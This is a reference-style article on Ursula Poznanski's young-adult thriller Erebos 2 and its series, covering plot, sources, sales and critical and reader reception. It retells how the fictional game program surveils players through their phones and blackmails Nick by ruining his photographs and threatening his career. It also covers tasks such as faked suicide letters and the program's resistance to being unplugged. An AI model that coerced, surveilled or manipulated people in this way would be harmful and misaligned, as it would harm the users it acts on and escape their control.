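# Erebos 2 by Ursula Poznanski: a manipulative program returns through smartphones

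## What is Erebos, and why did Poznanski bring it back?

*Erebos 2* is a German-language thriller for young adults by the Austrian writer Ursula Poznanski. It came out on 14 August 2019 and has 512 pages, according to the foreign rights folder of its German publisher, Loewe Verlag (2019). It is the sequel to the 2010 novel *Erebos*. Both books are about a computer game called Erebos, after the primeval darkness of Greek myth. The game talks with its players, watches them and gives them orders to carry out in the real world.

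Poznanski came to fiction rather late. She studied Japanese, law, journalism and theatre in Vienna, took walk-on parts at the State Opera and worked for years as a medical journalist (Lison and Standke, *Ursula Poznanski*, 2025). *Erebos* was her breakthrough, and since then she has published one or two novels a year, several of them about a technology such as drones or brain research.

### The first novel

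*Erebos* (Poznanski, 2010) opens with an unnamed speaker in the dark, whom everyone avoids. He or she explains that bait has to be beautiful, so that the prey notices the hook only once it is deep in the flesh. The story then moves to a London school, where Nick Dunmore, who is about sixteen, is worried because his friend Colin has stopped answering the phone. Colin misses basketball, comes to school with red eyes and begs for tips from two boys he used to mock. At one training session, only eight of the seventeen players turn up. In the corridors, pupils press flat, square packets on one another and refuse to say what is in them. This bothers Nick mainly because nobody has offered him one.

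His classmate Brynne finally does. Before she hands anything over, she asks whether he has his own computer in his room and whether his parents go through his things. She also makes him promise not to show the packet to anyone. It contains a DVD with "Erebos" handwritten on it. Nick runs two virus scans, which find nothing, and installs it.

At first Erebos looks like any fantasy role-playing game, with a ragged, nameless figure in a moonlit wood and bars for life and stamina. Nick meets a man at a campfire, who compliments him for climbing a tree to get his bearings. Nick types a string of nonsense, and the man smiles. When Nick asks who he is, the man says he is dead. Nick objects that the dead don't usually talk, and the man has a fitting reply to that too, even though Nick checks his connection and finds that the computer is offline.

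Further on, Nick meets the Messenger, a gaunt rider with yellow eyes, who sends him into a cave to receive a name. There the program prompts him for his real name. It rejects "Gargoyle", "Simon White" and "Thomas Martinson" and accepts only "Nick Dunmore", which a crowd of voices then whispers into his headphones.

The game may have found the name in Nick's mail program, which is on the same computer. The conversation at the campfire is harder to explain. In its notes on the book, Loewe Verlag writes that nothing supernatural happens in the story, but that a game that reacts so fast and simulates so perfectly is "technically not possible (yet?)". The program was ahead of real software from the start, so any claim that it has grown cleverer in the sequel has to compare it with what it could already do in the first book.

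After giving his name, Nick learns the four rules. First, he has only one chance to play, and the game is over for him if he wastes it, breaks a rule or lets his character die. Second, he must play alone, never use his real name inside the game and never mention his character's name outside it. Third, he must not tell anyone what the game contains, including friends, family and strangers on the internet; players may talk to each other only while playing, at the fires. Fourth, he must look after the DVD, because the game will not start without it, and must not copy it unless the Messenger tells him to.

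That last exception presumably explains the packets, and the other rules explain why nobody talks about them. Each player is alone with the program, cannot discuss it with anyone and has something to lose. Nick types "okay" after each rule and then creates his character, a dark elf with spiky blond hair who will be called Sarius. When Nick enters the tower to do this, Poznanski switches from the past tense to the present and calls him only "he" from then on, which helps show how quickly the game absorbs him.

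The orders for the real world, here called tasks, begin harmlessly. In the synopsis that Loewe Verlag wrote for foreign publishers, Nick photographs a couple in an underground car park and moves a box without knowing what it holds. Then he is told to put sleeping pills into a teacher's tea. Other sources describe this last task differently. A blurb at the bookseller Bookbot, apparently for a simplified edition, quotes an order to empty a small bottle into the vacuum flask of Mr Watson, who teaches English. *Ursula Poznanski*, a brochure from her Dutch publisher, Lemniscaat, describes the task as an order to kill someone. Loewe's version is the most detailed and probably the closest to the book, although Loewe also uses the word "poison" a few pages later.

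Nick throws the pills into a bin. He does not know that another player has the job of checking on him. The program learns what he has done and shuts him out for good.

Life outside the game then turns dangerous. Someone tampers with the brakes of a pupil's bicycle, causing a serious accident. Someone also pushes Nick in front of an Underground train, and other passengers only just save him. Nick teams up with Emily, the classmate he is in love with, and Victor, an eccentric computer expert, to trick the program and find out what it is for.

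They discover that its maker, a gifted game developer, is dead. Competitors had cheated and ruined him, and before he killed himself he built Erebos to take revenge on them through its players. His son Adrian, a shy thirteen-year-old at Nick's school, started handing out the discs on his father's orders and was strictly forbidden to play. The game's landscape is a disguised map of London, including the Underground. The fortress of the players' great enemy, Ortolan, corresponds to an office building in the city centre, so the players had unknowingly been rehearsing an attack on a real man.

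For the last task the program has picked players who will not stop to think. One of them is Helen, a classmate whom others mock for her looks and who has come to live entirely through her character. Nick, Emily and Victor prevent the murder at the last moment, and Helen ends up in psychiatric treatment. Nick calls the former players together to gather evidence, so that the man who destroyed the developer can answer for it by legal means, and Poznanski leaves open whether they succeed. (Anyone looking for the sequel's plot in English can easily land on this one instead, because UKLitag's *Erebos 2* retells the first novel under the second novel's title.)

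So the malice in the first book comes from a human, the developer, who set the program's goal before he died. The program pursues that goal with alarming skill but did not choose it. In a sense, the man at the campfire told Nick the truth at the start.

### Prize and sales

In 2011 *Erebos* won the German Youth Literature Award in the category judged by young readers. Poznanski told both her German and her Dutch publisher that this pleased her most, since she had written the book for teenagers. The jurors praised the book for letting readers follow Nick into the game and experience how easily it manipulates and changes a person.

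Sources disagree on how many copies the first novel sold. Loewe Verlag's *Erebos 2* (2019), an information sheet for foreign publishers, gives 880,000 copies and 34 languages. The rights folder, also from August 2019, lists the same 34 languages but one million copies on the German market alone. The lower figure is the later one, since the folder dates from before the sequel came out and the information sheet mentions the sequel's place on the bestseller list a week after publication. The safer figure is 880,000, because the million is rounded and comes from a sales brochure.

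Lemniscaat counts translations into 22 languages in an undated brochure. The publisher also writes there that the sequel had already spent a year on the German bestseller list, so the brochure dates from the second half of 2020 at the earliest, and the smaller count is the more recent one. Perhaps the Dutch publisher copied an old number, or Loewe included languages in which only other books by Poznanski had appeared. Neither publisher lists the languages. Annick Press published the English translation in North America in February 2012.

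### The reasons for a sequel

Readers had been asking for a sequel for ten years. In the interview with Lemniscaat, Poznanski says that she did not at first see what it could be about, because the story was complete and no mystery remained. She changed her mind because technology had advanced rapidly since 2010 and had altered daily life so much that a game like Erebos would have many new ways into its players' lives.

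Loewe gave German readers much less explanation. In its German product sheet, *Erebos 2* (2019), Loewe Verlag asks where Erebos would turn up in a fully networked present and adds only that Poznanski felt the time was ripe. The interview in the rights folder, from the same summer, does not discuss why she brought Erebos back. Poznanski does not mention a commercial reason, but there presumably was one, since Loewe calls *Erebos* the most successful book it has ever published.

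Her explanation fits her original aim. Poznanski told Lemniscaat that she no longer remembers exactly how the idea for *Erebos* arose, only that she carried it around for a long time and that it began as no more than "a book about a malicious game". The rest grew out of the question of what happens when a game forces its way into its players' real lives. Lison and Standke report that she discussed and drafted her first ideas in writing seminars at the Federal Academy for Cultural Education in Wolfenbüttel. In a letter to her North American readers, she described the book as a story about a real world and a virtual one that start to merge.

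Poznanski told Loewe that she had never played this kind of game herself, and that for research she read blogs and websites about addiction. She is interested in manipulation, which she finds everywhere in life, for instance in expectations about what people should find beautiful. When Lemniscaat asked whether she fears that someone might spy on her through her computer, she said no, but that she often wonders what Facebook knows about her.

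Changes in technology after the first novel left room for a sequel. Nick already uses Facebook and Twitter in 2010, but at his desk. He uses his phone for calls, and Colin lets calls go to voicemail when he doesn't want to be reached. The program needs a disc, a computer and a closed bedroom door, which is why Brynne asks her questions before she hands over the DVD. It relies on another player to find out what happens to a handful of pills. By 2019 nearly every teenager carried a phone with a camera, a microphone and a location sensor, always on and connected to the internet. A program with access to those phones would no longer need anyone to pass it on at school.

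### Where the second novel begins

Ten years have passed. According to Loewe Verlag's sheet for the paperback edition of *Erebos 2*, Nick is now in his mid-twenties and lives in a small flat in London, where he studies and takes jobs as a photographer. One day he finds a red E on his phone and recognises it at once. He did not install it, according to the blurb for *Erebos 2* on the library service OverDrive, and he cannot delete it.

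The same icon appears on the phone of Derek, who is sixteen, about Nick's age when Brynne gave him the DVD. Other pupils bully Derek, and things are difficult at home. He is suspicious only for a moment. The program asks strange things of him, but according to Loewe Verlag it also feels like an ally against the bullies and a refuge from his family. Derek resembles Helen, a player in the first novel, more than he resembles Nick. Nick was popular and fairly content, and played out of curiosity and because the game was so good, whereas for lonely players like Helen it made up for something missing in their lives.

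Poznanski uses these two characters to show the program's return from opposite perspectives. Derek knows nothing about it and starts playing willingly. Nick remembers what it did last time and wants no part of it, but it punishes him for refusing, so he plays as Sarius again while trying to find out who or what has revived it.

Erebos's terms have changed since Nick was at school. The old program let newcomers choose whether to enter or turn back, and told them they could stop at any time if they disliked the rules. Fear of expulsion kept them playing, but Nick would now be glad to be expelled.

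## How does the program watch its players and make them act?

In *Erebos 2*, the program cannot frighten Nick with expulsion because he never wanted to play again. It uses his photographs as leverage instead.

The most detailed account of how the program watches and controls its players is a review by meganschapterss on StoryGraph, a book-tracking website. Its English is garbled and looks like a machine translation from Dutch. At one point the program's name appears as "Forest of Honor", presumably because *ere* is an old Dutch form of the word for honour and *bos* means forest. Another user, thefantaysbookdragon, posted the same text word for word, so the two reviews count as one source. The publishers' blurbs support the outline, but they are promotional and vague about the plot.

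### Getting onto the phone

When the red E appears, Nick at first takes it for a coincidence, then realises that Erebos has found him again, according to Loewe Verlag. The Dutch blurb in Lemniscaat's *Auteursfolder Ursula Poznanski* mentions an advertising stunt as another innocent explanation for an app you never installed. Neither publisher explains how the program gets onto a phone or what stops Nick from deleting it.

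Lemniscaat adds that the program chooses its own users. In the first novel, it "recruits through word-of-mouth", according to Publishers Weekly, and a suspicious pupil could leave the disc in its packet. In the second, the program is already on users' phones when they first hear of it. Some of the players are characters from the first book and others are new pupils, according to meganschapterss.

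The game still runs on a computer, though it looks different from before and its colours seem wrong. The phone therefore seems to matter more for reaching people who are not playing than for playing the game.

### What it can see and hear

According to meganschapterss, the program listens in on its players and sees what they are doing, so it finds out sooner when someone does something forbidden. It presumably uses the phone's microphone and camera, although the review does not mention them.

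Loewe Verlag's information sheet for foreign publishers also includes location, describing the program as controlling "every technical device, monitors, GPS". The publisher's English product page has "every technical device and monitors around", which, read literally, would give the program power over any screen near Nick. The German blurb on Audible's audiobook page makes a narrower claim, that the program controls all of Nick's technical devices and monitors his every step. The English versions probably turned the verb "monitors" into a noun by mistake. If so, the program controls the devices Nick owns and uses them to track him.

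It is less clear whether the program reads private messages. Loewe Verlag states that the program obtains personal data and uses them to manipulate the players' lives, but doesn't specify which data. In its advertising, the publisher mentions WhatsApp, Instagram and Facebook only when inviting readers to "imagine the harm Erebos could cause today", which doesn't show that any particular scene occurs in the book. The idea fits the story, since a program in full control of a phone could presumably read whatever its owner reads.

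Even in the first novel, Kirkus Reviews noted, the Messenger knows "a startling amount about Nick from the outset". But once Nick left his desk, the program depended on other players to report on him. He carries a phone with him, and it can also overhear two people talking after they have switched off their computers. This matters because the program relies on its players not telling each other what they know.

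### How Nick loses his photographs and earns them back

Nick at first ignores the red E and refuses to follow the program's orders, so the program punishes him through his work. According to meganschapterss, pictures he has taken for a photography assignment disappear, and others come out distorted. The program then offers to let him get them back if he plays. He gives in, returns to the game as his old character, Sarius, and runs into some acquaintances there.

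The review doesn't specify whether the assignment is for a client or for his studies. Nick does both kinds of work, and losing either would hurt a student who supports himself with photography. According to Loewe Verlag, the program punishes him immediately for ignoring it and manipulates his job, studies and relationship until he has no choice but to play. It is unclear how the program interferes with the relationship or how it works out which loss would hurt him most, though the photographs on his devices may make that easy to infer.

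The program uses ordinary blackmail. It takes Nick's pictures and returns them as his reward for playing, so he gains nothing he did not have before. It also distorts some of them, perhaps to make sure he understands what is happening, since a whole set of misshapen pictures is harder to dismiss as an accident than a missing file. Keeping copies would help only if they were somewhere the program could not reach, and it controls all his devices.

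The bargain doesn't end when Nick has kept his side of it. The program can spoil his next set of pictures just as easily, so he has to keep playing to protect work he hasn't done yet. According to the audiobook's blurb on Audible, the program eases off only once he enters the dark world of Erebos again, which is well short of letting him go.

Later the program also uses Nick's skill as a photographer. It gives him the task of photographing children in schools, meganschapterss reports. He had to take pictures for it in the first novel too, of a couple in a car park, but he was a schoolboy then and almost anyone could have done it. Now he is a photographer, and presumably attracts less suspicion with a camera in a school than most strangers would. Taking the pictures is already harmful because it gives images of children to a program whose intentions nobody knows. The task is probably connected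 to the lost child behind the program's return.

### Why Derek needs no threats

Derek starts to play without any comparable punishment, as far as the publisher's summaries show. Loewe Verlag writes that the game captivates him at once. The blurbs do not describe what he sees when he first opens it, and Loewe Verlag does not name any of the "strange things" the program demands of him. He seems to keep playing because the game gives him the support and company he lacks at school and at home.

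The game can also attract people who aren't lonely. Poznanski had just written a second novel about what it does to people when Lemniscaat asked whether she would play Erebos herself. She said she probably would, out of pure curiosity. She would be an elf like Nick, or perhaps a dwarf, and would choose a bow because she prefers to fight from a distance.

With Nick, the program has to find something he values, damage it and keep watching him in case he resists. The threats make him obey, but they also make him an enemy, so the program can never trust him. He knows from the first day that someone is forcing him, and while he plays he looks for whoever is responsible, eventually with the help of Victor, the computer expert from the first novel.

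Derek is easier to control because he wants what the program offers. He has a reason to come back every day, and probably to keep quiet about it, since telling an adult might cost him the one place where he feels welcome. Loewe Verlag writes that he has become a *Spielfigur*, a piece in someone else's game, and that he notices almost too late. The English texts call him a "puppet" and a "playing piece". None of the blurbs uses such a word for Nick, although he is the one under open duress. That seems to me to fit the plot, because a player who knows he is acting under threat can at least look for a way out.

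The two kinds of pressure overlap, however. Once Derek depends on the game for company, the program can threaten him simply by withdrawing it, much as the fear of expulsion pressured players in the first novel. Nick once loved the game, and Loewe Verlag describes him as formerly addicted to it.

### What the program still needs people for

The program can do a great deal through devices alone. It installs itself on a phone, follows the owner, and spoils and then restores his photographs. But it needs Nick to go into a school and point a camera at a child. Derek's tasks presumably also require a person, but it is impossible to say how much harm they do without knowing what they are.

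Phones now do much of the recruiting and spying that players did for the program in the first novel, but the danger to the players is still physical. A boy who is in the game disappears, and Nick and Victor search for him and for the culprit. Meganschapterss identifies him as Emily's half-brother, but the wording leaves it unclear whether he is Derek or someone Derek meets. They find him unharmed. The review does not explain whether he vanished on the program's orders.

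## Is the program more independent and intelligent than before?

The missing boy in *Erebos 2* may well have left on the program's orders. According to meganchapterss, some of the young players run away from home and write suicide letters because a task requires it. These demands make the program seem to have acquired a will of its own, but so did the game in the first novel, until Nick discovered that a dead man's grudge was behind it.

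A program can be independent in some respects but not others, depending on who starts it, sets its goal, chooses the means and can stop it. In the first novel, the developer starts the program and gives it its goal, his revenge. He can't choose all the means, because he is dead by the time the pupils play. He could hardly have foreseen that Nick would throw the pills for his teacher into a bin. The program either decides by itself to expel Nick or applies a general instruction to a case its developer never knew about. Nick, Emily and Victor then prevent the murder, which thwarts the program but doesn't necessarily switch it off.

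### Who brings the program back

There is a person behind the program in the second novel too. According to meganschapterss, Nick finds out that it is somebody Victor knew, who belonged to the group that stopped Erebos in the first book. The motive seems to be a stolen child. A man who sells children to foster homes told the biological parent that the child was dead. Meganschapterss calls him "the husband of the kidnapped son", but the Dutch word *man* means both "man" and "husband", so the original probably referred to the man who had the boy.

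Meganschapterss doesn't name the culprit or say whether they are the parent of the lost child. The culprit is most likely the parent, because a parent who suspects that a child is still alive has an obvious use for photographs of children in schools, which the program tells Nick to take. Someone else could also have revived the program on the parent's behalf.

The third novel, *Erebos 3* (Poznanski, 2025), supports part of this account. In its opening chapters, Victor complains that the program had no use for him last time. The Messenger replies that there were reasons, which Victor may have understood afterwards. If Victor knew the culprit, the program had good reason to keep him out, since he was the player most likely to recognise that person. Nick also remembers an old school and a disused airport from the second game, presumably the scenes of its more dangerous tasks.

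In both books, a human starts the program, and its goal appears to come from a wrong someone suffered. The goal in the second book is easier to sympathise with, at least if it was to find the child. It is unclear whether the culprit also wanted to punish the man who took the child.

Lison and Standke, the editors of the 2025 volume on Poznanski, also point towards people as the cause. They list all three Erebos novels under computer games that manipulate reality "bzw. Technologiemissbrauch" (or else misuse of technology), and misuse implies a person responsible for it. But their wording also gives the game an active role, and it comes from a quick list of Poznanski's subjects that also includes virtual worlds and drones, so it is weak evidence.

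### Who chooses the means

The case for greater independence is stronger for the program's methods. One person could hardly have listened in on every player, invented all the tasks and noticed that Nick's photographs were the right thing to spoil. The program must have done much of this by itself, and meganschapterss doesn't mention anyone controlling it.

Nobody controlled the program in the first novel either, because its developer was dead and could no longer correct it or call off a task. The person who revives it in the second novel is apparently alive and could, at least in principle, have monitored it and intervened. In that sense, the program may have had more freedom in the first book.

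The suicide letters are particularly hard to interpret. They presumably make families believe that a living child is dead or about to die, which is almost exactly what the man did to the child's parent. Perhaps the culprit wanted others to feel the same pain and instructed the program accordingly. Or perhaps the program found the pattern itself, or needed players to vanish for a while and disregarded the effect on their parents. The plot summary fits all of these possibilities, which imply very different degrees of independence.

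In the first novel, the Messenger already decided when players could copy the disc, and the program selected the people for its final task. Lemniscaat's claim that the program chooses its own users is therefore weak evidence that it has become more independent.

### Who can stop it

In the second novel, Nick and Victor find the boy and Nick identifies the culprit. It is unclear whether the culprit shut the program down or it stopped because it had reached its goal.

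In Erebos 2, Nick apparently never tries the simplest remedy, unplugging his computer. He does so in the third novel while the Messenger is still talking, and thinks he should probably have tried it the time before. However, the Messenger has already warned him that pulling the plug would remove the program from his sight but not from his life.

After two quiet days, two clients cancel on Nick, who now works as a photographer. He finds eight new reviews of his business online, all bad and invented. In one, a user claims he turned up drunk. Someone has sent one of the clients, a baker, a link to the reviews through the contact form on the bakery's website. A banner on Nick's own website lists him as fully booked until November, and the site rejects his password when he tries to remove it.

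Then Nick's mail program opens by itself. As he watches, a message appears telling a famous photographer, who has shown interest in working with him, that her recent work has got worse. The cursor hovers over the send button. Nick gives in. The Messenger says he only wanted to do Nick a favour. Nick had said he had no time to play, so the Messenger says he was solving that problem.

Victor later offers to hack Nick out of the game. Nick declines because he suspects that the message is still stored somewhere, ready to send. Disconnecting him is therefore technically possible, but the program has already put the message out of reach.

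Nick had not tried pulling the plug in the second novel. The blackmail in this scene is very similar, but the failure of pulling the plug in 2025 doesn't prove that it would have failed in 2019.

### Has the program become cleverer?

Loewe Verlag suggested that the program is more independent and intelligent than before. Its German blurb for the hardcover opens by saying that Erebos is back "und hat dazugelernt" ("and has learned a thing or two"). In the English version for foreign publishers, Loewe Verlag writes that the program was asleep and "has improved". The German wording implies that the program did the learning, while the English is more neutral, because software also improves when somebody works on it. By the time of the later paperback, Loewe Verlag had shortened the headline to say only that Erebos is back.

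The English text also contains the odd claim that the program now starts to use Nick, "this time, the other way around", which implies that he used it before. At most, he used it for enjoyment, and in the first novel it already had him running errands whose purpose he didn't know.

It was also already remarkably intelligent. In a March 2012 review of the English translation, Publishers Weekly called the game "so complex that it might even be alive" and found elements of science fiction, mystery and even ghost stories in the book. The reviewer also noted that the players who investigate the game uncover "a surprisingly personal vendetta", which explains what the program's skill is for.

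The second novel gives good evidence that the program can hear and see more than before and interfere with more of Nick's life, but much less evidence that it reasons better. Spoiling a photographer's pictures is an effective threat, but a fairly obvious one to anyone with access to his computer.

The third novel allows a slightly better comparison because it opens with long conversations with the program. The Messenger understands what Nick and Victor say aloud and knows which side each is sitting on. He greets Victor by the name of his old character, Squamato, which Victor had forgotten, and adds that he never forgets anything. His tone has also become softer. He calls Nick an old friend, sounds almost compassionate and, shortly before the reviews appear, insists that he doesn't want to put him under pressure.

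This is skilful manipulation, but the man at the campfire and the old Messenger were also good at it. The larger change is again in what the program can reach. The electric shutters in Nick's flat move up and down by themselves just before it returns. When Victor wants to ring his friend Brody to ask if he wants to play, every screen in the room lights up with Brody's name and a message that the program will take care of him. Victor's calls to Brody then fail, while a call to Nick goes through at once.

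After three novels, the program can write an email to ruin a career, but it apparently still needs people for physical tasks such as theft. Somebody steals Nick's rucksack in a London park, and the stuffed raven that hung from it reappears in the game on the Messenger's shoulder. Nick concludes that another player took the rucksack as a task and received a reward.

### What the third novel changes

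*Erebos 3* came out on 14 August 2025, six years to the day after the second novel. According to *Erebos (Vol. 3)*, Loewe Verlag's page for foreign publishers, the game "reawakens" on Nick's computer and sends him and his friends to look for something without telling them what it is.

A person has woken it. In the prologue, an unnamed dark elf struggles over cliffs and through a swamp full of leeches to find the Messenger. He appears to be a former player, since he is out of practice and says that the Messenger has changed him. He has made a serious mistake, knows something he can't tell anyone and wants help. (Sarius is a dark elf as well, but Nick is dismayed when the program turns up in the next chapter, so the visitor is almost certainly someone else.)

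The Messenger listens, asks whether the story is true and says he will check it. He also asks why the elf doesn't take the simple route that everyone else would take. The elf fears that people would soon find out. This seems to satisfy the Messenger, who says the elf has brought him back and should leave the rest to him.

He agrees to deal with the matter "auf meine eigene Art" (in my own way). The elf receives no guarantee, and the Messenger will not help him get the result he hopes for. The Messenger does not care what is at stake. The elf has chosen silence and can now only stay silent.

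This is the clearest sign of independence in the series. The developer died after giving the program a goal, but the elf who brings it a problem is still alive, and the program takes over, decides how to handle the problem and refuses to let him interfere. It also checks the facts before it acts. A human still starts it and supplies the reason, so two of the four answers remain roughly the same, but the program is considerably more independent than before.

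The goal itself may be decent. Loewe Verlag's German product sheet, *Erebos 3*, quotes Sabine Janssen of the *Rheinische Post*, who lists a rampage among the novel's ingredients. The elf may know about a planned attack and be too frightened to report it. If so, the program is trying to prevent deaths, or at least to see whether its players can, though it says it doesn't care either way.

The program is typically indirect. The Messenger tells Nick to gather ten companions (four hunters, two fighters, two scouts and two planners) and lead them on a search against rival groups that have their own aims. When Nick asks what they are looking for, the Messenger says he is not permitted to tell him.

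That answer implies that someone or something has set the program a limit, so it may not be fully independent. The limit may come from the elf, who had asked the program to keep his identity secret, since revealing the object of the search might give him away. It could also be an old rule left by the developer. Or the Messenger may be lying, because a player who doesn't know the goal is easier to control.

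Soon after the events of the second novel, Nick bought a new computer and copied his old files onto it. He now suspects that these included remnants of the game, which have become active. He also considers that the program never really went away and only lay dormant until some impulse reactivated it. He is guessing, and he knows nothing about the elf, but his theory fits the prologue well enough. The leftover files would explain how the program could be on his computer, and the elf's request would explain why it became active when it did.

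The elf's journey is harder to explain with a few stray files. He searches for the Messenger for a long time and finds a whole world with a moon, a forest and a rider. Some working form of the program must have existed before the Messenger agreed to help him. Identifying the culprit in the second novel evidently ended that game but did not get rid of Erebos.

### When did it become an AI thriller?

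In its German product sheet, Loewe Verlag markets the third novel as a "Hochspannender KI-Thriller", a gripping AI thriller. The publisher doesn't use that label in its texts for the second novel, and instead featured smartphones and social media in its 2019 advertising for the book.

The idea was in the air, though. Reviewing *Erebos 2* for the *Tagesspiegel*, Rolf Brockschmidt found the technical possibilities in the novel thought-provoking and asked what AI can really do. Loewe Verlag liked the review enough to quote it on the hardcover's product sheet, but did not borrow the term for its own description. Calling the program an AI is a reasonable interpretation of how it behaves. It just wasn't how Loewe presented the story at the time. (On the later paperback's sheet, Loewe Verlag promises books "garantiert ohne KI", guaranteed without AI. This appears to concern how the publisher makes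 its books and has nothing to do with the plot.)

Poznanski has since discussed AI at least twice. The first time was in an interview with Lison and Standke in December 2024, eight months before the third novel was published. They list her view on the use of AI alongside her writing process, her favourite places to write and her work with a co-author, which suggests that they asked about AI as a tool for writers. *Ursula Poznanski über ihre Thriller »Die Burg« und »Teufels Tanz«* (Tischer, 2025) announces a podcast recorded on the last day of the 2025 Leipzig Book Fair, in which she talked about her attitude to AI, but mainly about the two thrillers and her love of the fair. Neither summary connects her opinions on AI with Erebos.

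## How did critics and readers receive the book?

*Erebos 2* sold well from the start. In its information sheet for foreign publishers, Loewe Verlag reports that the novel was number one on the bestseller list of *Der Spiegel*, a German news magazine, a week after publication. Loewe doesn't specify which of the magazine's several lists it means, but it was presumably the one for young people's books. Loewe's German product sheet for the hardcover lists a third printing in 2019, so the first two had presumably sold out or nearly sold out in under five months.

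The evidence from Austria, Poznanski's home country, is firmer. WKO's *monatsbestseller 10/2019* (2019), a monthly chart from the Austrian Economic Chamber, ranks *Erebos 2* first in the "Junior" column for the second month in a row. Jeff Kinney's latest diary was second both times, and none of the other eight titles had been in the top ten in September. The column also includes picture books and the *Guinness World Records*, so a thriller for readers of 14 and over was outselling books with a much wider audience.

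According to Lemniscaat, the book then stayed on the German bestseller list for a year without a break. The claim is plausible, but it comes from a "Did you know?" box in a promotional brochure, which doesn't name the list or give the book's position on it. Neither publisher gives sales figures for the sequel.

Loewe has kept the book in print, with a larger paperback in August 2022 and later a pocket edition at 12.95 euros, about two thirds of the hardcover's price. In April 2022, Leonine Audio released a German audio version. It lasts two hours and 32 minutes, so it must be a dramatisation or a heavy abridgement of the 512-page book.

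### Few translations

The sequel has reached far fewer languages than the first novel, for which Loewe Verlag counts 34. On its foreign rights page for the sequel's 2022 paperback, Loewe lists only two sales, Dutch and Hungarian. The Dutch edition is called *Erebos ontwaakt* ("Erebos awakens"). There appears to be no English edition, although Publishers Weekly called the first novel, translated by Judith Pattinson, a "stunning thriller".

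It is unclear why so few foreign publishers bought the book. Loewe had offered them a guaranteed translation grant, so the cost of translation is unlikely to fully explain it. A sequel is probably worth publishing only where the first book sold well, and nine years is a long time to keep a teenage audience. The list of foreign publishers may also be incomplete.

### What the newspapers wrote

Most of the available press criticism consists of sixteen short extracts on Loewe's product sheet for the hardcover. All are favourable, as expected in a publisher's selection. They come from newspapers, magazines, broadcasters and websites, nearly all German. The *Wiener Zeitung* is Austrian, but Loewe quotes no Swiss or Dutch critics and no journal of youth literature.

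Only six of the sixteen clearly concern the second novel, because they name it or mention a sequel. The other ten would fit either book. For example, Denis Scheck, who presents the television programme *Druckfrisch*, praises an exciting book about the dissolving border between real and virtual reality. That describes the first novel at least as well.

Four of the six reviews mainly say that the sequel is as good as readers could hope. Heike Manssen wrote in the *Hannoversche Allgemeine Zeitung* that it can certainly hold its own against its prizewinning predecessor. *Magazin Schule* found it just as addictive, and the book blog lieblingsleseplatz.de called it a worthy continuation. The *Westfalen-Blatt* thought Poznanski had again caught the mood of the time and recommended the book to adults too.

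Lilo Solcher of the *Augsburger Allgemeine* described a pull that draws readers into both the story and the game, where Poznanski gave her imagination free rein. Rolf Brockschmidt wondered in the *Tagesspiegel* what AI can really do, and called the book a virtuoso continuation of Poznanski's adventures from the digital world.

Two of the extracts that may not refer to the sequel also concern the technology. Tilman Spreckelsen of the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* admired the plot and compared Poznanski to Jules Verne because she imagines existing technology taken one step further. Andrea Kachelrieß of the *Stuttgarter Zeitung* wrote that Poznanski gives readers goosebumps by imagining what is possible. If both critics meant the sequel, they found the program credible, at least as an extension of real devices. Spreckelsen's comparison seems more accurate, because in 2019 a phone could listen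 to its owner, but no program could run a whole conspiracy through its players.

None of the extracts mentions Derek or the switching between him and Nick, although this is the most obvious change in how Poznanski tells the story. The quoted critics also raise no objections. The full reviews may well mention Derek and include criticism, which a publisher has little reason to quote.

Critics most often praise the book as addictive, which is slightly awkward for a novel about a game that its players can't put down. *Brigitte* and the teenage magazine *Popcorn* both describe it this way, and Kachelrieß compares its 36 chapters to crisps from an opened bag. Poznanski gives a more innocent explanation for why people keep reading. She told Lemniscaat that she plays a game with her readers, in which she tries to mislead them and they try to spot her hints.

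### Readers' ratings

Readers are less uniformly enthusiastic than critics. In The StoryGraph's summary of 576 reviews, as of July 2024, 77% of reviewers call the novel adventurous, 51% tense and 46% dark. The list of moods is evidently incomplete, because it omits "mysterious", which 14 of the 17 readers who chose any moods on two pages of individual reviews selected. Only 18% found the pace fast and 10% found it slow. Most of the rest presumably chose "medium", a more moderate verdict than that of the critics who compared the book to crisps.

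Only 14% thought the characters develop strongly, while 39% said they do not and another 39% that it's complicated. Yet 60% found the characters lovable. The likeliest reading is that people enjoy Nick and his friends without thinking that the story changes them much. That may not bother them, since 58% also regard the book as driven by its plot and only about 1% as driven by its characters. (Reviewers can skip these questions, so the percentages probably represent fewer than 576 people.)

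Poznanski told Lemniscaat that she would like readers to remember her books for an exciting story and characters who have come to feel like friends, and that she hopes the books also give them something to think about. The StoryGraph figures suggest that she largely succeeded with the story and characters. But only 1% of reviewers chose "reflective" as a mood, so Brockschmidt's thoughtful reaction seems to have been unusual.

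The summary gives no average rating, but ten readers on The StoryGraph's review page for *Erebos ontwaakt* gave the book between 3 and 5 stars, averaging 4.05. Ten ratings are far too few for a reliable average, and people who read a long sequel have usually liked the first book. The ratings don't show what these readers gave the first novel, though several compare the two in their comments.

### Better or worse than the first?

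The most common complaint is that the sequel is less gripping than the first novel. One reader, reading_ani, started it soon after finishing the first and thought it fell well short in many places, but still gave it 4.25 stars and said it wasn't a bad book. Another, marox, also found it less gripping, especially the passages set inside the game, but still very exciting.

Solcher, by contrast, found the game one of the book's attractions. Both reactions make sense. In the first novel, readers learn the rules together with Nick, and much of the tension comes from not knowing what Erebos is. In the second, Nick knows the game and plays because he has to. Derek is new to it, but most readers already know the game and may be waiting for him to catch up.

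The harshest comment comes from helenehannailona, who gave 3 stars, the lowest of the ten ratings. The reviewer found the book quite good and very exciting, but felt it was a poor copy of the first book and would have preferred a separate novel without Erebos. That would have removed the comparison but also much of the plot, because Nick's fear depends on what he remembers and the solution depends on someone connected with the group that stopped the program the first time.

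Those connections were the best thing about the book for angijumanji2, who had expected a disappointing sequel but gave this one 5 stars. Some of the references to the first novel were so shocking that the reader sat stunned on the bed. Since helenehannailona disliked the same dependence on the earlier book, how fondly a reader remembers the first novel probably matters.

One reviewer on LibraryThing, another book-cataloguing website, found the sequel more authentic than the first book. The reviewer writes that the pupils now behave like pupils and that the original main characters have grown up. This fits Poznanski's decision to make an adult and a teenager the two main characters, which few other comments touch on.

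Opinions of the ending differ too. The LibraryThing reviewer was puzzled almost to the end and did not see the solution coming. The website Krimi-forum also called the solution extremely unexpected, in one of the extracts that may be about either book. The reviewer seriesly gave the book 4 stars and liked the twists and the return of old characters, but found the ending "a bit of a let down" after so much suspense. These opinions don't necessarily contradict each other, since a surprising solution can still feel too small for what came before it.

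Readers hardly mention surveillance in their comments, although Loewe built its advertising around it. The exception is meganschapterss, who says surveillance makes the game more dangerous than ever and briefly concludes that the novel was worth reading.

### Little attention from scholars

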